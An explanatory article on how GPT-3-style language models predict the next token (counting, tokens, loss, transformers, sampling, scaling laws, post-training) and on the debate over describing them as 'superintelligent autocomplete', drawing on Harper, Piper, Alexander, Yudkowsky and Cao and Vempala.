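# Next-token prediction in GPT-3 style language models, and the claim that they are superintelligent autocomplete

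## How a language model predicts the next token

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a sentence, it computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. A second, much simpler program picks one of these candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By repeating these steps, the two programs can write an essay or a piece of software. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, works this way, as do the chat assistants that followed it. Phones have long used a cruder form of the same method to offer to finish a user's message, which is why many people describe language models as autocomplete. Calling them "superintelligent autocomplete" also makes a strong claim about their abilities.

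### Counting words

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) did next-word prediction by hand, using books, to show how closely a purely statistical process could approach English. He started with 27 symbols, the letters and the space. Drawing every symbol with equal chance gave text that began "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Drawing them at their English frequencies, about 12 percent for E and 2 percent for W, gave "OCRO HLI RGWR". Next he let each letter depend on the one before it, and then on the two before it, which produced near-words such as "GROCID" and "PONDENOME". He then switched to whole words. Drawing words independently at their usual frequencies gave "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD", and drawing them according to how often they follow the preceding word gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

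He produced the later samples without a table of frequencies. He opened a book at random and picked a letter on the page. Then he turned to another page, read until he met the same letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. He searched for that new letter on another page, and so on. The more often one letter follows another in the book, the more likely he was to pick it, so the samples had the right frequencies. They read acceptably over about twice the range used to construct them, but he stopped at pairs of words because "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

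Computers later took over the labor. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the n − 1 words before it, by counting. With n = 2 the estimate is

P(word | previous word) = count(previous word, word) / count(previous word)

A larger n takes in more context and makes the text more natural, but no collection of text is large enough to supply all the counts it needs. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) mentions a collection with counts for over a billion five-word sequences from the internet of 2006, yet most reasonable sequences of even modest length have never occurred anywhere. When Williamson wrote, Google found no page containing the phrase "tickled an echidna". A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^25 five-word sequences, while GPT-3's entire training run covered about 3 × 10^11 words and word fragments. Most of those 10^25 sequences are nonsense,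 but there are still far too many sensible ones for people to have written them all down.

If a sequence has never appeared before, its estimated probability is zero, which makes the probability of any sentence containing it zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual fix, which is to add one to the count of every possible sequence. This removes the zeros, but it treats "tickled an echidna" and "tickled an although" as equally likely if neither has appeared before. A better predictor would have to use evidence from sentences about tickling cats and dogs, which isn't possible by counting exact sequences.

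### Tokens and the loss

Modern models read and write in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Tokens are a compromise between whole words, which would make the vocabulary enormous and leave the model unable to handle new words, and single letters, which would make every text very long. One common way to choose them, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors in a large body of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Williamson's example splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with "tickled" in two pieces and "echidna" in three. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of around 100,000 tokens.

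Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every one of those tokens, given the text so far. This may look like a narrow skill, but a rule of elementary probability turns it into a probability for any text whatever:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the probability of the text is their product, 0.09. This rule is exact because each probability can depend on all the earlier tokens. An n-gram model approximates it by using only the last few tokens, which makes the counting possible.

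Training uses the loss to measure how well the model's predictions fit real text. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For the three tokens above, the individual losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, and their average is 0.80. Logarithms turn products into sums, so lowering the loss on a text is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. A model that gives each of 100,000 possible tokens the same chance has a loss of about 11.5. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but nobody can build one for ordinary writing, because writers have real choices about what comes next. Shannon called the uncertainty that remains entropy, and defined it as minus the sum of p log p over the possible outcomes. No predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy.

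The model is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Gradient descent improves them in small steps. A computer runs the model on a batch of text, calculates the loss, and works backward through the chain to find how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. The text needs no labels because it already contains the correct next token at every position. Williamson reproduces samples from a small model at several points in its training on Shakespeare. After 200 steps, its continuation of "To be or not" is close to random letters. After 1,000 steps, the line reads "To be or nothing are good men", and by step 2,400 it reads "To be or not to be some of you shall know".

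### The transformer

The T in GPT stands for transformer, a design for such a chain of arithmetic that dates from 2017. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position, since word order matters. Training sets the numbers in the table along with all the other parameters. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so what the model learns from text about cats can help it predict text about echidnas.

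A fixed vector per token is too crude because a word like "bank" needs different treatment beside "river" than beside "withdraw". The transformer handles this with attention, which lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions. The network multiplies each vector by matrices of learned numbers to produce three others, called a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query of "bank" entry by entry with the key of each token up to that point, then adds up the products to get a total for each token. A high total means a good match. The network rescales the totals so that they don't grow with the length of the vectors, then turns them into weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the weighted average of the values. If "river" has the largest weight, the vector for "bank" moves toward the geographical sense.

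Each layer does this many times in parallel with different matrices, so one comparison can track grammar while another tracks which person a pronoun refers to. A small network then processes each position separately. The next layer repeats the procedure on the resulting vectors with its own parameters, and so on through the remaining layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

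Attention in a GPT model uses only the current and earlier tokens. Otherwise the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. The computer can still process all positions of a passage at once, so a single run over 2,048 tokens yields 2,048 predictions to score. Earlier networks processed text one token at a time and carried forward a running summary, in which information from far back tended to fade. They were also slow to train, because each step needed the result of the one before.

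### From scores to a written text

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Hohm gives the example of a text that begins "The capital of Germany is". If the only possible next tokens were "Berlin" with a score of 2, "Bonn" with 1 and "Paris" with 0, the three powers would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

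Suppose the training text is an old West German schoolbook and the next token is "Bonn". The loss at this position is minus the logarithm of 0.24, the probability the model gave "Bonn", or about 1.41, whether or not the book is out of date. Had the token been "Berlin", the loss would have been 0.41. With a softmax, the way to reduce the loss is to raise the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lower every other score in proportion to its own probability. Here "Bonn" should go up by 0.76, while "Berlin" goes down by 0.67 and "Paris" by 0.09. Applying that correction to the scores in full would raise the probability of "Bonn" to 0.55 and lower the loss to 0.60. Real training spreads the correction over all the parameters, and keeps it tiny because the next ten books may well have "Berlin". Over many texts, the probabilities drift toward how often each continuation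 occurs in similar contexts.

When the model generates text, an operator can sharpen or flatten the probabilities by dividing all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Bonn | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
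| Paris | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At temperatures near zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, and at very high temperatures all tokens become equally likely. Hohm recommends a temperature slightly above 1, arguing that the unaltered probabilities produce boring text.

The program generates text in a loop, a process called autoregressive generation. It splits the user's text into tokens, runs the model, and uses only the probabilities at the last position. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Each new token requires another run through all the layers, which is why, as Williamson notes, companies typically charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The program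 doesn't go back to change a token it has appended, and that token becomes part of the text to continue, just like the user's own words.

Picking the most likely token at every step can miss the most likely text. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another opening token has a probability of 0.4 and a continuation at 0.9. The first text has a probability of 0.18 and the second 0.36, but a program that always picks the most likely token will miss the second. One remedy is to keep several partial texts at each step and compare their total probabilities. OpenAI's researchers kept four when they tested GPT-3 on tasks with free-form answers.

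### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, with 96 parallel attention computations in each. Its context, the text it can take into account, is 2,048 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 English words. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

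The filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60 percent of the training text. Another 22 percent came from WebText2, a set of pages found through collected links, and the rest came from two collections of books and from Wikipedia. These shares reflect the team's judgment about quality. Common Crawl was more than twenty times the size of WebText2, but the team drew on it less than three times as often. Training passed through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. The paper takes its title from the finding that GPT-3 could take up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues also trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full size, to test a forecast that the loss would keep falling along a smooth curve.

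That curve came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which reported that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the computation used in training, as long as the other two are not limiting the model. Hohm quotes the exponent for parameters as 0.076, which means that ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent. GPT-3 and its smaller siblings extended the trend for computation by another factor of a hundred, with at most a slight departure.

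Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with both size and data in it:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of the text itself, which training cannot reduce. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so the predicted loss is about 2.00. About four fifths of the avoidable loss comes from too little data. These figures are more an illustration than a measurement, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their own text and tokens. Because the exponents are small, halving the second term takes nearly eight times the parameters, and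 halving the third takes about twelve times the tokens.

Since computation grows roughly with N times D, the formula implies a best way to divide a fixed computing budget between size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice was to put most of any increase into size. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same computing budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Although this difference is small, Chinchilla beat Gopher, as well as GPT-3, across a large range of tests.

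Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust such formulas. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by as much as 15 percent, but that the fit and the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, held under every interpretation of those sizes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the same formula predicted the loss of large runs poorly, with larger errors for runs further from the small ones used to fit it. These results are compatible, since a formula can divide a compute budget well between parameters and training tokens and still predict the exact loss poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical fits whose slope can change from one regime to another,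 and Williamson sees little theoretical understanding of where the exponents come from. The formula also predicts only the average loss over all tokens. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better results on a broad range of tasks, but the formula does not predict which task a model will learn to do next.

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and recent developers use far more. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, describes a model with 314 billion parameters, 12.5 trillion training tokens and a context of 256,000 tokens. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 250 billion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and a context of one million tokens. Both models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, but the comparison with GPT-3 is loose because they use only a small part of their parameters for any one token.

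### Base models and post-training

The training described so far produces a base model, trained only to predict text. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to insult, lie or produce gibberish as the pages it came from. Post-training is all the training that follows, and consists of imitation of good replies, human feedback, and rewards for correct results. Imitation keeps the loss defined above and changes only the kind of text, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, while feedback and rewards introduce a different objective. Developers often test base and post-trained models separately. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, uses a different set of tests for its post-trained model, covering instruction-following, reasoning and chat. Post-training changes the parameters, and therefore the probabilities, but current chat models still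 generate text one token at a time in the same loop. Some save time by drafting several tokens ahead and then checking them, as the model underlying *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) does. Researchers are also developing diffusion language models, the subject of *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which fill in many positions of a passage over repeated passes.

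## What the autocomplete claim says

The comparison with autocomplete is older than GPT-3 and began as a plain description. In *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models*, Warden (2024) recalls that researchers used to treat a language model as one step in a larger system, such as a speech recognizer, and likens its job there to autocomplete. In *Writing with the machine*, Sloan described a plugin that finished his sentences using a recurrent network, a type later displaced by transformers, which he had trained on old science fiction. He affectionately called the result "autocomplete" and likened it to having "a deranged but very well-read parrot on your shoulder".

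GPT-3 got a mixed reception when OpenAI gave selected users access in July 2020. Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought it might be the year's most newsworthy event, and the technologist Azeem Azhar, who compared its flaws to those of Gutenberg's first press. Gwern, a writer who experimented with it at length, called it "qualitatively different" from GPT-2 because it could pick up a task from examples in the prompt. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) also called it "completely mindless" and compared it to a scrapbook of snippets glued together on demand, but admitted that nobody was clear about what went on inside. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the hype was "way too much". Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, collected the headlines and found most of the articles more measured than their titles. He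 worried that GPT-3 said accurate things only when textual statistics happened to line up with the truth.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, tried to show by experiment that GPT-3 is mindless. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty narrator with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell the mixture, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers decide to wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that the system learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". They also reported that GPT-3 correctly called the juice safe when they recast the story as a multiple-choice question, but objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but neither answer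 about the juice is much evidence of what GPT-3 had learned. The multiple-choice question had two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. And a story in which someone drinks a liquid he can't smell leads readers to expect a death, so a storyteller who knew grape juice was harmless might still write one.

The label "stochastic parrot" followed in 2021, in a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that it stood for a broad critique of the size of the models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The idea that the models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. People later used the phrase without the rest of the critique, alongside "glorified autocomplete", as a general account of what the systems are. The Cleverest's blog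 post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), however, limited the claim in its title to the present and allowed that more general intelligence might follow.

Some academics make the comparison carefully. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, part of a course on living with chatbots, Bergstrom and West call language models "vastly more powerful" than a phone's autocomplete but the same in principle. They add that training on human feedback teaches the models what people want to hear. But they conclude that a chatbot guesses which words would have followed the question in its training data, which seems to conflict with their account of training on feedback.

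Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses the comparison in *The persona selection model* (2026). It says the first phase of training produces something like "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine", and argues that accurate autocomplete requires simulating the people who appear in the text. Writers in 2026 therefore disagreed about whether the comparison was a reason to expect little or a lot of these systems.

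### Four claims

"Superintelligent autocomplete" is not a quotation from any of these writers. It is a description with two halves, and whether the halves conflict depends on what "autocomplete" asserts. People use the word for at least four claims:

- **Output:** the system writes token by token, drawing each token from a probability distribution.
- **Training:** the training rewarded it for predicting text.
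- **Process:** inside, it uses only surface statistics about which words go together.
- **Limits:** its abilities therefore stop somewhere short of real reasoning or understanding.

The output claim is compatible with superintelligence, but the limits claim conflicts with it, so someone who accepts the limits claim can use the phrase "superintelligent autocomplete" only as a joke.

The output claim is true of GPT-3 and of nearly all current chat models, but little follows from it. For example, one program might multiply numbers by the school method, while another looks up answers in a memorized table. After "37 × 48 =", both could give "1776" a probability of 1. Their probabilities for this one question wouldn't distinguish the programs, but their probabilities for questions missing from the table would.

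The output claim doesn't imply a limit on ability either. The product rule for the probability of a text applies to any source of text, including a brilliant mathematician writing proofs, so in principle some next-token predictor matches her exactly. Miessler, in *A new way to explain LLM-based AI*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who holds that any well-posed problem is equivalent to predicting "the next token of the answer". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2024) quotes, notes that the tokens don't have to be words and could equally be patches of an image, molecules or choices of action. None of this shows that training can find such a predictor, or that a transformer of practical size could run it. There may well be limits of that kind, but an argument for them has to come from the data or the architecture, because predicting one token at a time doesn't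 imply them.

The training claim is true of base models, and in the simplest case the process claim follows from it. Among all models that look only at the previous word, the one with the lowest loss on its training text is the table of counts described earlier, which contains only word statistics. A transformer can implement other solutions, and gradient descent favors any change that lowers the loss, whatever kind of computation it strengthens. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *next token prediction is a misleading term*, gives the example of a textbook sentence that begins "Nine plus nine makes". A model can memorize that answer, but for sums that its training text never contained, it would need something closer to addition. The objective is the same in both cases, so knowing the objective isn't enough to determine which method the model uses.

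The same post points out that a model trained to predict one token at a time can learn to prepare for text well beyond the next token. Attention draws on earlier positions, so when training works backward from a mistake, it also adjusts the computation at those positions. The computation at the third word of a paragraph therefore has to help predict both the fourth word and the fortieth.

People also draw conclusions about a model's internal process directly from the procedure for training and running it. *A.I. Isn't People*, an early 2026 essay in the newsletter Today in Tabs, argues that language models aren't black boxes because Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. Those lines specify how to train and run a model, but they don't contain the parameter values that training produces. Researchers say they don't understand what those values jointly compute.

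According to Lin, inferring a model's limits from next-token prediction confuses a training objective with a finished product. A company adds instructions, search tools and programs that carry out the model's requests and return the results to its context. GeneGPT, for example, gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. AlphaEvolve pairs language models with a program that scores their proposals and keeps the good ones. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. The models in both systems still produce tokens one at a time.

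These results are evidence against the limits claim when it is applied to whole systems. A defender could reply that the databases and the scoring program were mainly responsible for the results, and that the model itself remains a shallow guesser. GeneGPT doesn't settle that, since looking up a gene doesn't require a deep understanding of genetics. Lin also doesn't think that models understand as people do. He says they have "functional understanding" in bounded domains, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but that they lack beliefs, intentions and experience.

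Lin also finds the confusion in publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats linguistic and scientific plausibility as opposites and distracts from the more useful question of how the author produced the text and checked it against primary sources.

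### Harper, Piper and a reader

The best-known recent dispute over the label began on 6 June 2025, when The Atlantic published Tyler Austin Harper's essay "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works". Harper was responding to the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had predicted systems "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted models that understand the world. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, Harper calls this a conceptual error. He writes that language models are "impressive probability gadgets" that write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. The blogger jsr6720, in *ai and the man behind the curtain*, thought this was an oversimplification but that it got quickly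 to the central point.

Harper's passage makes three of the claims without distinguishing them. The first, that the models make statistically informed guesses, describes their output. The second, that they do this instead of thinking, is about process, and the third, "cannot, and will not", is about limits. The passage gives no separate reason for the second or third.

Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in early 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She calls the label "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely false as worded but mislead careful readers. A base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, and her main argument is that "almost all of the intelligent behavior" of AI systems comes from the training done afterward, called post-training.

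Piper also points out that a chat model will write deliberately unpredictable text on request, which seems odd for a machine that produces the most likely next word. That argument is weaker, because the probabilities depend on the request, and surprising text is the likely continuation of an instruction to write something surprising. Her last argument is based on what Claude did while she worked on the article. It installed an old language model on her laptop within five minutes. In another window it was modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, read it and fixed the fault. Piper complains that Harper kept citing his essay against the prediction that AI will soon transform employment. She has a good case here, because whether software "understands" in some demanding sense doesn't settle whether it can do someone's job.

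A reader replied in the comments that Harper was right and that models at every stage are next-token predictors. According to the reader, fine-tuning shifts the distribution of their predictions, but nearly all the information they contain comes from the base model. The reader added that the companies merely take care to make the predictions sound like a character.

Piper and the reader disagree largely because they are discussing different claims. The reader defends the output claim, which Piper's account of training does not refute. Piper attacks the training claim, which is incomplete for any current chat model. Whether the word "prediction" still fits is partly a matter of taste. Base training compares the model's forecast with the actual next token in text that somebody else wrote. When developers reward whole replies, there is no correct next token, and the probabilities describe only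 what the model itself will write. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes rewards for automatically checkable answers as a major new stage of training in 2025, so this difference matters more now than it did for GPT-3.

They do disagree about one factual matter, which is how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. Neither offers a measurement, and the two positions are closer than they sound, since a model could get its information from one stage and the habit of using it well from another. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (2026) gives Piper some support. Models had to say whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. When long worked examples were rare in the data, learning by prediction alone took extreme amounts of data or computation, but training with rewards afterwards enabled the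 models to generalize. The task is artificial, though the paper reports similar effects in Llama models. Anthropic, whose view is closer to the reader's, holds that later training refines a character the base model could already play, but leaves open whether such training also adds goals "beyond plausible text generation".

### Alexander's levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, also published in early 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten differs from Piper in being willing to set the later training aside. He argues that applying the label even to a system shaped by prediction alone confuses the process that shaped it with the way it works. He describes parallel levels for people and machines.

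| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost pressure | Evolution, favoring survival and reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
| Learning | Predicting the next sense impression | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge and methods, such as carrying the one | Probably a world model |
| Low-level machinery | Patterns of activity in nerve cells | Geometrical patterns in the network's vectors |

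A world model here means internal representations that track how the thing under discussion works, not just which words go together. Alexander's main comparison is with evolution, which built human brains by selecting for reproduction. Yet a person solving a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even indirectly, and a monk uses a brain that evolved to promote reproduction when he decides to take a vow of celibacy. By the same reasoning, a network trained on prediction need not contain anything like the thought "what token comes next?"

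The comparison with evolution disproves the rule that selection for one thing always produces a mechanism that serves only that thing, since human minds are an exception. But it can't show what happens inside a language model. Evolution also produced bacteria by the same criterion, and bacteria don't do mathematics. Likewise, the table of word counts and the transformer can share an objective but work in completely different ways. Alexander's "probably a world model" therefore needs separate evidence.

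Gradient descent also controls a model more tightly than evolution controls an animal. Evolution selects for the number of descendants an animal leaves over its whole life, and it works through a genome that, as Alexander says, is too small to specify most of what the animal knows. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, batch after batch, in response to errors on particular tokens. A language model might therefore stay closer to its objective than people do to theirs. That wouldn't make it shallow, since understanding a subject well is one way to predict text about it, but the model may not be as free from its training objective as the monk is from evolution's.

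Alexander calls the comparison "slightly off" because it pairs the outermost level for people with the learning level for machines. Predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input, fits the table better. But that comparison depends on the theory being right, whereas nobody in this debate doubts evolution.

As direct evidence, he cites work by Anthropic on how Claude decides where to break a line of text. The model tracks its place in the line using a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This is plainly more than counting which token tends to follow which. But laying out text is a narrow skill, so the work provides little evidence about whether Claude has a comparable grasp of chemistry or of other people.

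One commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that the post rebuts a bad argument against machine intelligence without showing that machines are intelligent. Another objected that people don't only predict their next words, but also generate them for a reason and evaluate them before speaking.

### What would settle each claim

Anyone who can read the program that runs a model can check the output claim. The training claim is already documented, so the useful question is how much each stage of training contributed. Researchers can study this by testing the same model before and after a stage.

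The process claim is harder to test. Researchers can look for internal representations of what a text describes, then alter them to see whether the output changes accordingly. The second step is needed because a network may contain information that it never uses. Researchers can also train small models on artificial worlds whose rules they know completely. Without looking inside a model, they can ask it questions on which familiar wording and the correct method lead to different answers. The cranberry juice story was an attempt at this. A better version would use many stories, vary the wording, include some drinks that really are dangerous, and compare the score with chance.

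One well-checked success refutes the claim that a text predictor cannot do a certain thing, but a failure may show only that a particular model failed with a particular prompt. Marcus and Davis took one of their test stories from a 1972 doctoral thesis and noted that it was still beyond the reach of language technology. Their finding applied to the systems of 2020 and could not show what a larger or differently trained predictor would do.

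The word "superintelligent" also requires a comparison with capable people on the same tasks. Lin recommends reporting the prompts, tools and settings along with the score, and two medical trials show why. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same model and cases, the doctor and the model first assessed each case independently, and the model then combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources.

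## What good prediction requires in theory

Some theorists have proposed several arguments that text predictors are limited in what they can do, while others have argued that prediction isn't capped at the human level. Both sides base their arguments on the loss that models are trained to minimize.

### What the loss measures

The gap between a predictor's average loss and the entropy of the text has an exact form. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, state it for texts of n tokens:

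n × expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the source's probability of producing a text to the model's probability for that text, averaged over texts from the source. It is zero if the two probabilities always agree and positive otherwise.

The earlier model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.67, "Bonn" 0.24 and "Paris" 0.09 after "The capital of Germany is". Suppose that 80 percent of the texts with this opening continue with "Berlin" and 20 percent with "Bonn". The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 1.41, or about 0.61. The entropy of an 80–20 choice is 0.50, so the divergence is 0.11. The model can remove this divergence by giving "Berlin" 0.8 and "Bonn" 0.2, but its expected loss can't fall below 0.50 as long as it makes the same prediction for all these texts.

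However, if the title page shows that the book was printed in West Germany in 1975, the next token is almost certainly "Bonn". The entropy in the equation is conditioned on all the preceding text, including the title page. If the title page always determines the next token, the entropy at this position is zero and all 0.61 is divergence. To remove it, the model has to connect the date of printing with the capital.

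Expected loss is measured over new text from the same source as the training text, so a model can lower it only by capturing real structure in the text. Memorizing the training text helps only where the same passages turn up again. The loss doesn't depend on what form the model's knowledge takes, so a bare list of years and capitals would lower it as much as an understanding of German history.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

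Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting human text can be harder than writing it. Many people assume that a model trained on such text will level off at the ability of its writers, which he said confuses prediction with imitation. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list could pick two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model predicting from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer for primes of several hundred digits. The product determines the factors, so their entropy is zero and any loss on them is divergence.

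Predicting ordinary text can also require more knowledge than writing it. A scientist writing a results section only has to report what happened, but a model predicting that section has to anticipate the outcome of the experiment. The newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a disease they don't understand, noting that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict "fever" and which drug will help reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

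*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a model could draw on more knowledge than any single human has, because developers train it on almost all sources of text. It could also use software tools and search through options much faster than people can.

These arguments show that the prediction task leaves room for improvement beyond the human level, but not that training will get a model that far. In one reply to Yudkowsky, the example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption. But if a trained player wins a third of the time, we can't infer its ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

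Gradient descent makes small changes that each lower the loss a little. It is poorly suited to finding a method for factoring large numbers, because a half-finished method predicts the digits hardly better than no method. Lists of large primes are also a tiny part of the training text, so even a perfect method would barely change the average loss. Medicine is more promising, because a slightly better theory of a disease gives slightly better predictions, and many documents are relevant to it.

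Another reply is that much of a model's useful thinking may come from copying the steps people use to reason. One test is to compare a model's answers when it predicts the outcome of a news story directly with its answers when it predicts what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second request gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying those steps. The model could still combine and repeat them in ways that no individual does, but its ability would depend more on human methods than Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

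### What a low loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala tried to prove something definite about models with a low loss, using distinguishers. A distinguisher is a program that reads the beginning of a real text and the next k tokens, which are either the real ones or the model's, and outputs 1 or 0. It might check whether the grammar is correct or whether a sum adds up. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over positions in the text. For example, if it outputs 1 when it finds a fault, and does so for 30 percent of the model's continuations and 10 percent of the real ones, its advantage is 0.2. Many tests of language models are distinguishers, since they check whether an answer has some property.

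Cao and Vempala show that any distinguisher's advantage over k tokens is at most the square root of (k/2 × the divergence per token). But this limit is weak in practice. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, the terms for size and data add 0.31 to GPT-3's loss, which is an estimate of its divergence per token. At that divergence, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, once k reaches 7. To guarantee an advantage below 0.05 over 100 tokens, the divergence would have to be 0.00005 per token, about 6,000 times smaller.

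Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the model has the lowest loss possible for a network of its size. Given a window of k tokens, a tolerance ε, and limits on the distinguishers' size and running time, they prove that, with probability at least 0.9, training networks of just two sizes is enough to find a model whose text none of these distinguishers can tell from real text with an advantage above ε. The network's size grows only polynomially with k and 1/ε, and doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

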